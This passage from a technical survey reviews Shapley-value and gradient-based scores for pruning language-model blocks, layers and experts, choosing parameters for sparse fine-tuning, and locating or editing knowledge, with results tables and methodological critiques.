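Most of the published evidence for pruning language models with Shapley values comes from studies whose players are much larger than single weights. In SV-NUP, the method from the non-uniform pruning paper, the players are a model's 32 transformer blocks, each made of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The payoff is 1 divided by perplexity. SV-NUP scores a block by testing every combination of present and absent blocks in a small window around it, usually five or seven blocks wide, while keeping all blocks outside the window. With a window of five, this takes about a thousand runs, compared with 4.3 billion for every combination of all 32 blocks.

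The scores then set a separate sparsity for each block, and Wanda or SparseGPT chooses which weights to prune inside it. The rule rescales the scores to between 0 and 0.2, subtracts them from the target sparsity, and adds back their average to keep the overall sparsity on target. If three blocks had the highest score and the other 29 the lowest, a target of 70% would give the three a sparsity of 52% and the rest 72%. The formula fixes the gap between the most and least pruned blocks at 20 percentage points, but it doesn't guarantee the paper's claim that every block stays within 10 points of the target.

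The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 at 70% sparsity.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.68 | 5.09 | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Wanda | 70.84 | 41.10 | 57.20 | 34.06 |
| Wanda with SV-NUP | 34.95 | 15.92 | 29.56 | 20.46 |
| SparseGPT | 18.42 | 13.74 | 17.87 | 14.39 |
| SparseGPT with SV-NUP | 15.10 | 11.06 | 14.84 | 12.48 |

SV-NUP lowered SparseGPT's perplexity by 18.01% on LLaMA-7B and 19.55% on LLaMA-13B. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these percentages don't directly show how much of the loss added by pruning SV-NUP removed. On LLaMA-7B, pruning with SparseGPT added 1.18 to the loss, and SV-NUP reduced this by about 17%, to 0.98. The pruned model is still much worse than the original.

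At 50% sparsity there was almost no gain. SparseGPT's perplexity fell from 6.87 to 6.83 on LLaMA-7B and from 6.60 to 6.58 on Llama 2 7B, but rose on two smaller models, TinyLLaMA and OPT-2.7B. The LLaMA-7B figures may overstate the gain, because the 50% results are the best of three window sizes, chosen by perplexity.

The gains at 70% are too large for that objection to explain them away, but they don't show that the Shapley value produced them. OWL also prunes blocks unequally, sparing those with more outliers (unusually large internal values). The paper compares SV-NUP with OWL at 50%, but at 70% it compares SV-NUP only with uniform pruning. The baseline also varies a lot between laboratories. SparseGPT at 70% left Llama 2 7B with a perplexity of 17.87 in this paper and 29.62 in the runs by Xiong and colleagues. Calibration text probably explains part of the difference, since the SV-NUP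 paper used WikiText-2 for both calibration and testing.

The window gave better results than a more faithful estimate of the Shapley value. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, perplexity with Wanda was 7.06 using the window and 7.11 using a general Shapley estimator. With plain magnitude pruning, it was 15.98 and 17.48, respectively. The differences are small, but they agree with the earlier argument about budgets. The window leaves out coalitions with only a few blocks, which describe models no one would use.

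### Scores that account for the pruning method

SV-NUP treats an absent block as skipped entirely, although the pruner removes only some of its weights. In Marini's version, a block outside the coalition stays in the model with 2:4 sparsity, so the score measures the harm of pruning the block this way. Marini then prunes blocks one at a time, starting with the lowest score, and leaves the rest dense. Marini tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

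The first block of Llama 2 7B scored differently in the two games. Skipping it was very harmful, so the original scores protected it from pruning. Pruning it with Wanda did little harm, so the new scores put it fourth in line to be pruned. Pruning the last block by weight size raised perplexity sharply, but pruning it with Wanda lowered perplexity.

For each model, Marini measured perplexity after every step and calculated the area under the curve. The thesis reports results for five models and three pruning methods, which were weight size, Wanda, and its successor Wanda++. Scores from the matching method (Wanda scores also served for Wanda++) beat the original ones in all 15 combinations, though by less than 1% in three. Near the end of the curve, with one block left dense, the original scores were better in four combinations and tied in one. On Llama 2 7B with weight-size pruning, keeping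 one block dense gave a perplexity of 15.8 with the matching scores and 26.0 with the original ones, compared with 37.8 when every block was pruned.

Splitting each block into its attention and feed-forward parts didn't help. Marini also found that the SV-NUP paper doesn't report the weights for averaging inside the window. The thesis tried two versions and kept the better one for each method, so its comparison with the original is imperfect.

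When the players are single weights, the removal game sets an absent weight to zero, as pruning does. But the Shapley value is computed with half of the other weights removed on average, whatever the target sparsity.

### Removing whole layers

Ding and colleagues remove whole layers, which does make the model faster. They define the payoff as the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's, measured on ten short passages from books. They ran 8,000 pruned versions of Llama 2 7B with 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 layers left, and trained a small network with 64 hidden units to predict the payoff from the list of remaining layers. This took about 15 minutes on one older Nvidia V100 chip, and scoring every layer with the predictor took another 15. They estimate that measuring the payoffs directly would have taken one to two weeks.

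The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 for Llama 2 7B. SLEB re-scores the layers after every removal, while ShortGPT scores a layer by how little it changes its input.

| Layers removed | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 14.69 | 18.87 | 24.61 | 38.12 |
| SLEB | 14.24 | 19.47 | 27.45 | 58.12 |
| ShortGPT | 16.65 | 36.37 | 81.96 | 157.99 |

Perplexity differences of about 2% mean little here. The values move in steps of 1.6% or more, probably because the code stored the loss in a low-precision format. The result for nine layers is robust. Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with other calibration texts and other numbers of sampled models, and every run gave a perplexity between 24.6 and 25.8, below SLEB's 27.5. For twelve layers, the runs ranged from 38.1, the headline figure, to 61.9, from a run that used ten times as much calibration text as the headline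 run.

With twelve layers removed from Llama 3 8B, SLEB had much lower perplexity than the Shapley-based method on WikiText-2 (126.9 against 304.5) but higher perplexity on two other text datasets. The two methods were closer in average accuracy on nine tasks. With nine layers removed from Llama 2 7B, the Shapley-based method averaged 46.9% and SLEB 45.4%, compared with 61.9% for the original model.

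When Ding and colleagues drew the 8,000 models at random instead of fixing the number of surviving layers, perplexity was 60.0 instead of 24.6 after removing nine layers, and 115.6 instead of 38.1 after removing twelve. The predictor is accurate only near the sizes it trained on. It explained about 94% of the variation in payoff on models of those sizes, but only 25% when most of the test models had 16 layers or fewer. The method therefore works best when it averages over models about as large as the one the engineer wants, so its scores are estimates for a particular range of sizes rather than classical Shapley values.

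### Removing experts

Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded. Deleting experts therefore saves memory, and each layer has few enough of them to treat each one as a player.

In *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate each expert's Shapley value by sampling. Their method, Shapley-MoE, stops each sample early, once too few experts remain for stable results, and concentrates on the sets of experts that the router favours. When they removed 25% of the experts from Qwen2-57B-A14B, perplexity rose by 0.92 and the model kept over 96.4% of its average accuracy. They report that their pruned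 models outperform those from earlier expert-pruning methods.

Stopping early leaves out the small coalitions, as do SV-NUP's window and Ding and colleagues' sampling, so all three methods differ from the exact Shapley value in the same way.

Pruning experts can also work well without Shapley values. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MoNE*, replaced redundant experts with lightweight substitutes and reported an accuracy drop of only 0.14 on the same model with the same share of experts pruned. The two tests may not use the same tasks, and the substitutes take up a little memory, so this doesn't settle which method is better.

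*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) defines the payoff of a group of experts as the number of tokens that the router sent to exactly that group, so it doesn't need to measure the loss. One run of the original model over the calibration text supplies all the data. Zhang reports competitive accuracy on three models with 20% and 40% of the experts removed. But this payoff doesn't measure how much worse the predictions would be without those experts. Zhang also scales the estimates so that removing an expert from a group can never raise the payoff, so the method can't identify a harmful expert.

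The choice of model and calibration text can matter as much as the scoring method. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) compared five criteria on two models, with general text, code and mathematics as calibration data. No criterion was best in every setting, so a new score that does best with one model and calibration set may not do best with another.

### A control for single weights

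These experiments support using Shapley values to decide how heavily to prune each block, or which layers and experts to remove, but they provide little evidence about scores for single weights. Most of them measured performance by running models with parts removed, so they don't test the Taylor expansion, the Fisher approximation or the interaction terms. In SV-NUP, a standard pruning method still chose the individual weights. Xu and colleagues score individual parameters and report more effective compression, but an improvement over older rankings could come from the gradient alone.

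The control proposed earlier, which runs the same pipeline with diagonal and with blockwise curvature, would settle the question. One formula covers both, and the weight on the interactions, *w*, is the only thing that changes:

$$-\theta_ig_i+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{n,i}^2+\frac{w}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{n,i}(A_n-a_{n,i})$$

As before, $a_{n,i}$ is the weight times its gradient on text *n*, and $A_n$ is the sum of these values over the block. Setting *w* to 0 gives the diagonal score, setting it to ½ gives the blockwise Shapley score, and setting it to the target sparsity gives the budget-specific score. The last two scores are the same at 50% sparsity, so the experiment must also include 20% and 70%, where they differ.

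All versions of the score should delete the same share of every matrix, so that only the ranking differs. The engineer should test each mask with and without SparseGPT's correction, since correction may change which weights are safe to delete. The comparison should include Wanda and SparseGPT as baselines. It should also use several calibration sets to measure the noise, because differences at 50% sparsity are often only a few per cent. Chen and colleagues compared versions of their score in a similar way for fine-tuning, but their results don't apply to deletions.

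If the diagonal score beats Wanda, the gradient and curvature of the real loss are worth the extra backward pass. If *w* = ½ also beats *w* = 0 by more than the noise, including interactions between weights helps. Including them could instead hurt by giving redundant weights extra credit, an effect that *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* reports. If the two settings tie, an engineer can use the diagonal score and ignore the game theory.

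## Choosing which parameters to fine-tune

Fine-tuning only some of a model's weights saves memory, because Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. At four bytes per average, these take up 24 GB for three billion weights and 1.2 GB for 5% of them. An engineer can also store each fine-tuned version as a list of changed weights instead of a full copy. Keeping the other weights fixed also helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task.

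### Important weights can be bad weights to train

A removal score measures how much the model currently relies on a weight, which can be a reason not to fine-tune that weight. For example, training only the largest weights of the small OLMo model severely reduced its accuracy. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) argue that large weights probably hold the features a model learned during its original training, so changing them risks damaging those features.

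One common rule for choosing weights is to train those with the largest gradients, which imitates full fine-tuning, including its forgetting. Another is to train the weights the model relies on least, which protects its old abilities, but those weights may be useless for the new task too. The two rules can select some of the same weights. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and an image model, the largest gradients tended to belong to small weights. The match was loose, though. In the image model, even the smallest 10% of weights didn't include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients. The group's optimizer, NanoAdam, trains only small weights and updates its selection during training. Because it chooses them without gradients, it is a good baseline for more elaborate scores.

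The update game fits the task better, because it scores each weight by how much training it should lower the validation loss.

### From sensitivity to expected gain

In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) ranked weights by how much the model's predictions change when each weight changes. Their method, FISH Mask, computes the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix on examples of the new task, selects the *k* weights with the highest values, and trains only those.

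In BERT-large, a language model with 330 million parameters, training only the 0.5% of weights with the highest Fisher information gave an average score of 82.6 on the GLUE language-understanding tasks, compared with 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 76.8 for training a random 0.5%. As few as 32 examples were enough to choose a good set of weights, and the true Fisher information did no better than the empirical version.

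A fixed mask worked less well for training from scratch. An image classifier that could change only 0.5% of its weights reached 78.5% accuracy with one fixed mask and 90.5% when the mask changed every epoch, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

The mask can also be applied after training. When Li and colleagues compared Adam's squared gradients with the Fisher for FISH Mask, they fully fine-tuned BERT-large, kept the new values of half the weights and reset the rest to their original values.

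A sensitivity score is an average of squares, so it is never negative. It measures how strongly a weight affects the predictions, but not whether training the weight would help. The table illustrates this with three weights and two training examples. The expected gain is the mean training gradient times the validation gradient, leaving out the learning rate.

| | Training gradients | Mean | Validation gradient | Fisher score | Expected gain |
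|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 3, −3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Weight 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Weight 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

FISH Mask would choose weight 1 first, but that weight's two gradients cancel, so a step on both examples wouldn't move it. It would choose weight 2 next, but training that weight would raise the validation loss. FISH Mask would choose weight 3 last, although it is the only one worth training.

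Forgetting could explain the negative validation gradient of weight 2. Suppose the new task's loss has a gradient of 1 for this weight, and a loss that measures old abilities has a gradient of −2.5. DualSFT multiplies the second loss by 0.8 before adding it to the first, so the validation gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. Without the second loss, weight 2 would have the highest expected gain of the three weights.

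If the validation loss were identical to the training loss, the expected gain would be the square of the mean gradient, which is never negative. The sign of the gain is therefore informative only if the validation loss measures something the training loss doesn't, such as performance on new examples or retention of old abilities.

### DualSFT step by step

DualSFT, by Chen and colleagues, selects the weights with the highest signed scores. The numbers below are for Llama-3.2-3B and the Magicoder coding exercises.

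1. Set aside 1,024 examples for the validation loss and 2,048 "anchor" examples for measuring forgetting. The final training uses neither set.
2. Warm up the model by training all its weights for one epoch on another 5% of the data, which takes about 86 steps. Save the curvature estimate that Adam supplies.
3. Add up the training gradient *G* over the remaining 101,000 or so examples, with the weights fixed at their warmed-up values.
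4. Compute the validation gradient *v*, which is the gradient on the validation examples plus 0.8 times the gradient of the forgetting loss on the anchors.
5. Score every weight by its expected gain minus the diagonal curvature correction, and keep the 5% with the highest scores.
6. Discard the warmed-up weights, reload the original ones and train only the selected 5% on the new task, for three epochs.

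Reloading matters because the warm-up changed every weight, and the 95% outside the mask should keep their original values.

The forgetting loss compares the original and warmed-up models' predictions on the anchor examples using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token, the gradient of this loss with respect to the token's logit is the new probability minus the old one. If the warm-up raised a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the gradient is 0.3, and a gradient descent step would lower the probability again. Computing the loss requires no data from the model's original training.

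The method also multiplies each example's loss by a confidence weight. To compute the weight, it divides the original model's average entropy per token by the logarithm of the vocabulary size and subtracts the result from 1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an entropy of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.96 and an entropy of 2.5 gives 0.79, so this weighting probably makes little difference.

The forgetting loss only helps to choose the mask, and the final training minimises the new task's loss alone. The anchors come from the same coding data as the training examples, so the forgetting loss measures how far the model's answers to coding exercises have drifted. It doesn't directly measure changes in common sense or general knowledge, which the later tests of forgetting cover.

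The selected weights are unevenly spread across the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The five layers with the most selected weights contain 42.4% of the mask but only 17.9% of the candidate weights, while the first ten layers contain only 8.2% of the mask but 35.7% of the candidates.

The scores are based on a plain gradient step, but the final training uses AdamW, a version of Adam. Adam's first steps move most weights by about the same distance, however small their gradients are. A weight with a tiny training gradient and a large validation gradient therefore gets a low score, even though Adam would move it about as far as most others. Using Adam's step in the score might produce a better mask.

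### Choosing the training examples too

DualSFT scores training examples with the same terms, summed by example instead of by weight. Here are the terms for the three weights in the previous example. Each is the validation gradient times the training example's gradient, divided by two because the step averages two training examples.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Example's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
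| Example 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Example 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| Weight's score | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

An engineer choosing one weight and one example would pick weight 3 and example 1. But with weights 1 and 2 frozen, both examples are worth 0.5. Example 1 scored higher only because of weight 1, which won't be trained. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an example's score includes its effect on weights that will stay frozen, and that a weight's score includes the effect of examples that the final training will leave out.

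Reselecting the examples using only the trainable weights, with the parameter mask fixed, had little effect in practice. About 77% of the selected examples stayed the same, and the original selection had 5.2% less predicted benefit than the new one. Training on the reselected examples raised the overall test score by only 0.14 points, while selection took 45% longer. Reselecting the weights for a fixed set of examples gained even less.

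Selecting both weights and examples reduced training to 5% of the weights and 10% of the data. The whole process took 7.4 GPU-hours, 6.5 for selection and 0.9 for the final training. At the speed of the final training, using all the data would take about nine GPU-hours, so selection saves a modest amount of time.

### Results on three models

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B on Magicoder. They measured the new skill with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and old abilities with the average score on four tests of school science, physical common sense, general knowledge and mathematics word problems. Each cell gives the old-abilities score, the HumanEval score and the mean of the two (the overall score), averaged over three runs. LoRA, the most common way to fine-tune with limited computing resources, freezes the model and trains a small add-on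 to each weight matrix.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.9, 28.7, 39.8 | 56.8, 35.4, 46.1 | 73.3, 61.0, 67.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.2, 44.7, 45.0 | 50.4, 58.1, 54.3 | 67.1, 75.6, 71.3 |
| LoRA | 48.1, 41.5, 44.8 | 53.3, 54.7, 54.0 | 69.9, 70.3, 70.1 |
| NanoAdam | 48.6, 43.5, 46.1 | 55.1, 56.3, 55.7 | 71.6, 73.4, 72.5 |
| TALR | 50.7, 44.1, 47.4 | 56.4, 57.5, 56.9 | 72.4, 75.4, 73.9 |
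| DualSFT, 5% of weights | 49.8, 44.5, 47.1 | 56.0, 57.5, 56.8 | 71.7, 75.2, 73.4 |
| DualSFT, 5% of weights and 10% of data | 50.5, 43.7, 47.1 | 56.2, 56.7, 56.5 | 72.2, 73.8, 73.0 |

Models fine-tuned with DualSFT's masks learned the new task almost as well as fully fine-tuned models. On Llama, the HumanEval gap was one problem in total across all three runs. The score for old abilities fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points with a DualSFT mask, compared with 5.7 to 6.4 points with full fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models but learned less of the new task.

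DualSFT beat NanoAdam, the best of the four other methods for selecting weights, by about one point overall on each model. On Llama, DualSFT solved only five more HumanEval problems in 492 attempts. But it also won by about one point when Llama and Gemma were trained on mathematics problems, and by 1.7 points in a single run on general instructions, so a small advantage is probably real.

TALR gets slightly better results than DualSFT without choosing which parameters to train. It gives less weight in the loss to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. According to *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a token with loss $\ell$ gets the weight $\exp(-\ell/\tau)$, with a minimum of 0.01, where $\tau$ is the median average loss of the texts in the batch. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and a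 token with a probability of 0.05 gets the minimum.

The best version of DualSFT scored 0.16 to 0.46 points below TALR overall, which is within the variation between runs. DualSFT's advantage is that it trains fewer weights. TALR changes the loss and DualSFT changes the mask, so an engineer could combine them.

### Where the improvement comes from

Chen and colleagues tested whether DualSFT's score is better than plain sensitivity by training Llama-3.2-3B on all the data with several 5% masks. In the table, "matched" means that the mask used the same warm-up, scoring data and learning rate as DualSFT.

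| Score used for the mask | Old abilities | HumanEval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISH Mask, before warm-up | 47.79 | 42.89 | 45.34 |
| Empirical Fisher, after warm-up | 48.14 | 43.09 | 45.61 |
| Squared batch gradients, matched | 47.61 | 43.29 | 45.45 |
| DualSFT, first-order only | 49.07 | 43.90 | 46.49 |
| DualSFT, with the diagonal term | 49.76 | 44.51 | 47.13 |

The Fisher masks all scored about the same, so the timing and method of measuring sensitivity hardly mattered. The first-order DualSFT score did 1.04 points better than the matched Fisher score. But unlike the Fisher score, it has a sign, uses held-out data and includes the forgetting loss.

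The forgetting loss may account for most of the gain. In the version of DualSFT that also selects data, removing this loss lowered the overall score from 47.12 to 44.68 and the score on old abilities from 50.54 to 47.28. Replacing it with a penalty on the distance from the original weights gave an overall score of 45.86, and weighting that penalty by the Fisher diagonal gave 46.71. The Fisher masks used no information about old abilities, so the comparison is partly unfair to them. Testing a first-order score without the forgetting loss would show how much the sign and the held-out data contribute.

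The diagonal term added another 0.64 points, although, as in the fidelity tests, the published formula makes it too small to matter. That gain could be random variation between runs, but removing the term from the version that also selects data lowered the overall score by 3.01 points. A drop that large is too much for random variation and again suggests that the code differs from the formula.

None of these gains are evidence that weights cooperate, because the diagonal score has no interaction terms. Model Shapley keeps the interactions inside each block, but its reported fine-tuning gains, like its pruning results, need to be compared with a diagonal score computed from the same gradients.

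### Scoring LoRA ranks in coalitions

LoRA can be written as adding the product $P\Lambda Q$ to each frozen weight matrix, where *P* and *Q* are thin matrices and $\Lambda$ is diagonal. Each diagonal entry, with its column of *P* and its row of *Q*, is one "rank", and setting the entry to zero removes that rank. Standard LoRA gives every matrix the same number of ranks. *ShapLoRA* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats the ranks as players and uses the ranks' scores to decide which matrices get more.

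They start with 16 ranks for each of the 224 matrices in Llama 3 8B, which gives 3,584 players, and train them to convergence. They then score the ranks on validation data, drop half of them, and retrain the rest from new random values.

To score the ranks, they zero a random subset, calculate the absolute value of weight times gradient for each parameter, and average these values within each rank. They repeat this for 90 random subsets and average the results. The share of ranks they zero varies from 10% to 90%, which resembles how the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight.

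The result is not a Shapley value, though, because of the absolute value. Suppose removing a rank raises the loss by 1 in half the coalitions and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The rank's Shapley value is zero, but averaging absolute values gives it a score of 1. The scores also don't add up to the payoff of the full set.

ShapLoRA averaged 72.1% on seven question-answering and mathematics tests, compared with 68.7% for standard LoRA with about the same number of trainable parameters. Most of the gain seems to come from parts of the procedure other than averaging over coalitions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, standard LoRA scored 78.8%. Scoring the ranks once, with all of them present, raised this to 81.8%, and averaging over coalitions raised it to 82.8%. On PIQA, the physical common-sense test, the three figures were 81.4%, 83.6% and 84.5%.

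The last step in each comparison does test whether cooperation matters, because only the coalitions differ. Using coalitions added about one point, but only with enough random subsets. With 18 subsets instead of 90, results on PIQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU were slightly worse than without coalitions. Zhao and colleagues found almost no further improvement when they used 900.

### Choosing whole rows with pruning scores

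A mask that selects scattered parameters saves less memory than its size suggests, because a simple program computes the gradient of the whole matrix and then discards most of it. *An Efficient Row-Based Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Li and Bhaskara, 2025) avoids this by training whole rows, each of which belongs to one output neuron. The trainable rows form a small separate matrix, so the program never computes the other gradients.

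They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 256 general instructions, training about 2% of the parameters, and measured average accuracy on nine tests. Their method used 17.6 GB of memory in addition to the model and reached 60.86%. LoRA used 23.5 GB and reached 60.69%. RoSA, which combines LoRA with a scattered mask, used 44.7 GB and reached 60.78%. On Llama 3 8B, their method again used about 6 GB less than LoRA but was slightly less accurate, at 64.50% against 64.82%.

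They chose the rows with scores from the pruning literature. One is the length of the row as a vector. Another is the absolute value of the first-order removal score, which sums weight times gradient over the row. Computing the exact gradient took too much memory for their purposes, so they estimated it by comparing the loss with random noise added to all the weights to the loss with the same noise subtracted. A single estimate is almost useless for ranking the rows, but they estimated that an average of 1,280 would put a typical pair in the right order about 84% of the time.

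| Rows chosen by | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.25 | 64.00 |
| Length of the row | 60.86 | 64.50 |
| Estimated gradient times weight | 60.94 | 64.67 |

The scores beat random choice by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. This could be because removal scores are poorly suited to choosing what to train, or because 256 examples change the model too little for the choice of rows to matter. FISH Mask beat a random mask by much more, 5.8 points, but on BERT and with single weights.

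Chen and colleagues compared DualSFT with several other ways of selecting weights, but not with choosing 5% of them at random. Some of its advantage over full fine-tuning may therefore come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

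## Editing knowledge and interpreting the model

People use rankings of weights to support three claims, each of which needs its own test. The first is that deleting the top-ranked weights damages a behaviour, such as answering geography questions. The second is that engineers should change those weights to alter a fact. The third, and most ambitious, is that the ranking explains how the model produces its answers.

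| Claim | Test | Necessary comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The weights matter for a behaviour | Delete them, then measure that behaviour and several others | As many weights chosen at random, by size or by gradient |
| They are the right weights to change | Edit them, then test the new fact, rewordings of it and unrelated facts | The same editing method applied elsewhere in the model |
| They explain the behaviour | Predict the result of an intervention that played no part in the scoring | Other explanations that fit the same scores |

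*Model Shapley* proposes using its scores for targeted knowledge injection. That use belongs in the second row, so deletion experiments alone can't support it.

### Locating a fact and then editing it

The standard way to change a single fact is called locate-then-edit. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known example. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

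1. Run the prompt and save the hidden vectors that each layer passes on for each token. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but copy in the saved vectors for one token at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those vectors carried the fact. Repeat this for every token and layer.
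4. Choose a layer with a large effect, averaged over many facts, and change the "down" matrix of its feed-forward part so that the prompt produces the new answer.

Steps 1 to 3 are called Causal Tracing. The change in step 4 is the product of one column and one row, so it can alter every weight in the matrix in a coordinated way.

Three scores measure whether an edit worked. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. The paraphrase score is the same calculation on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures whether the model's answers about similar subjects stayed the same, and a score of 1 means that their probabilities did not change. For example, after an edit that moves Paris to another country, the model should still place Marseille in France.

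### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps choose which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, already knew, and edited each one at nine different layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at a layer should work best for facts with a strong trace there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

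ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation probably came from failures at the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

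A change in one layer may override information that the model accumulates in others. Tracing finds the layers that carry a fact, but these can differ from the layers where an edit would have the right effect.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. From the model's 1,024 attention heads, Wang and Veitch picked the 16 whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. When they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, however, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, which weakens the first result as evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time,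 and five of them worked as well as fine-tuning the heads' output matrices in every layer. Anyone who compares high-scoring weights with random ones should therefore optimise the edit equally hard for both.

The best layer to edit seems to depend much more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra found in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) that one layer works well for nearly all the facts in a data set, though it differs between models. They also found that a small related data set is enough to identify this layer. An engineer can therefore test each layer once per model without tracing individual facts.

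Location can still matter if it is known precisely. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance where a model would store certain knowledge. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let text about each group update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

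They then applied existing unlearning methods, which are meant to remove information from a model, to three of the groups. The models stopped giving the details, but the methods had mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the correct weights, it erased the details and withstood the attacks. This is the best evidence that locating weights can be useful. However, ordinary training doesn't confine a person's details to a chosen set of weights, so knowledge learned that way may be harder to isolate.

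Hase and colleagues tested the tracing of hidden vectors, not scores for weights. An update score could suit editing better because it estimates the effect of a change rather than the amount of information at a location. Its validation loss could combine the loss on the new answer for reworded prompts with a penalty for changes to neighbouring facts, much as DualSFT's covers both a new task and old abilities. The method would have to beat ROME at the model's best layer, a strong baseline.

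### Writing new knowledge into less important weights

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, AAAI 2026) finds weights that contribute little to general knowledge and trains only those, to avoid forgetting, whereas the usual approach is to find the weights that hold a fact and overwrite them.

The program scores rows of the "down" matrix in each feed-forward layer, where each row produces one number of the layer's output. It runs questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and scores each row with a version of integrated gradients that averages the gradient over seven steps as the row's output grows from zero to its actual value. The published formula omits the usual multiplication by the output, so the scores measure average sensitivity and don't add up to the change in the model's prediction. The program then selects the rows that most often score among the lowest in their layer, taking the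 same number from every layer. It trains only these rows and freezes everything else.

Wang, Ping and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to call software tools, then measured how much its scores fell on six tests of general ability, from trivia to coding.

| Method | Trained parameters | Tool-use accuracy | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
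| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows, with LoRA | 16 million | 57.2% | 1.3% |

LoKI clearly forgot less, but the experiments don't show how much the scores contributed. In a second task, with a small Qwen model, forgetting fell from 8.9% when 10% of the rows were trained to 0.5% when 30% were. Training more weights should not reduce forgetting, and Wang, Ping and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lower learning rate they used with more rows.

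Choosing 10% of the rows from the whole model, with no quota per layer, gave 30.5% forgetting with the lowest-scoring rows and 39.0% with the highest-scoring rows, against 8.9% for the standard method. Spreading the rows evenly over the layers therefore mattered more than the difference between low and high scores. A comparison with random rows, spread the same way, would show whether the scores are necessary.

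In a deletion test, zeroing the 1% of rows that most often scored highest lowered general test results by 36.7% on average, while zeroing the lowest 1% lowered them by 11.4%. The scores separate more important rows from less important ones, but the low-scoring rows still matter.

### Gradient times weight as a rival

The closest alternative to parameter Shapley values is WAG, the first-order score of weight times gradient that Datta and colleagues study. A Shapley score adds curvature, and its blockwise form also adds interactions between parameters. These extra terms are justified only if the Shapley score outperforms WAG.

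The strongest evidence for WAG is that deleting a tiny number of weights with extreme scores makes a model collapse. Datta and colleagues also prove that, among all small relative changes of a given total size, the one proportional to minus the WAG scores raises the loss fastest. This proof doesn't explain the collapse, because deleting a weight changes it by 100%.

It is also unclear what the fragile weights do. Most of them were in the final layers for coding, mathematics and common-sense tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, up to 6,665 of them were in the last layer, which has 224 million weights. But the average size of the scores was largest in the early and middle layers. Which layers appear to matter therefore depends on whether one counts the weights with extreme scores or averages the scores.

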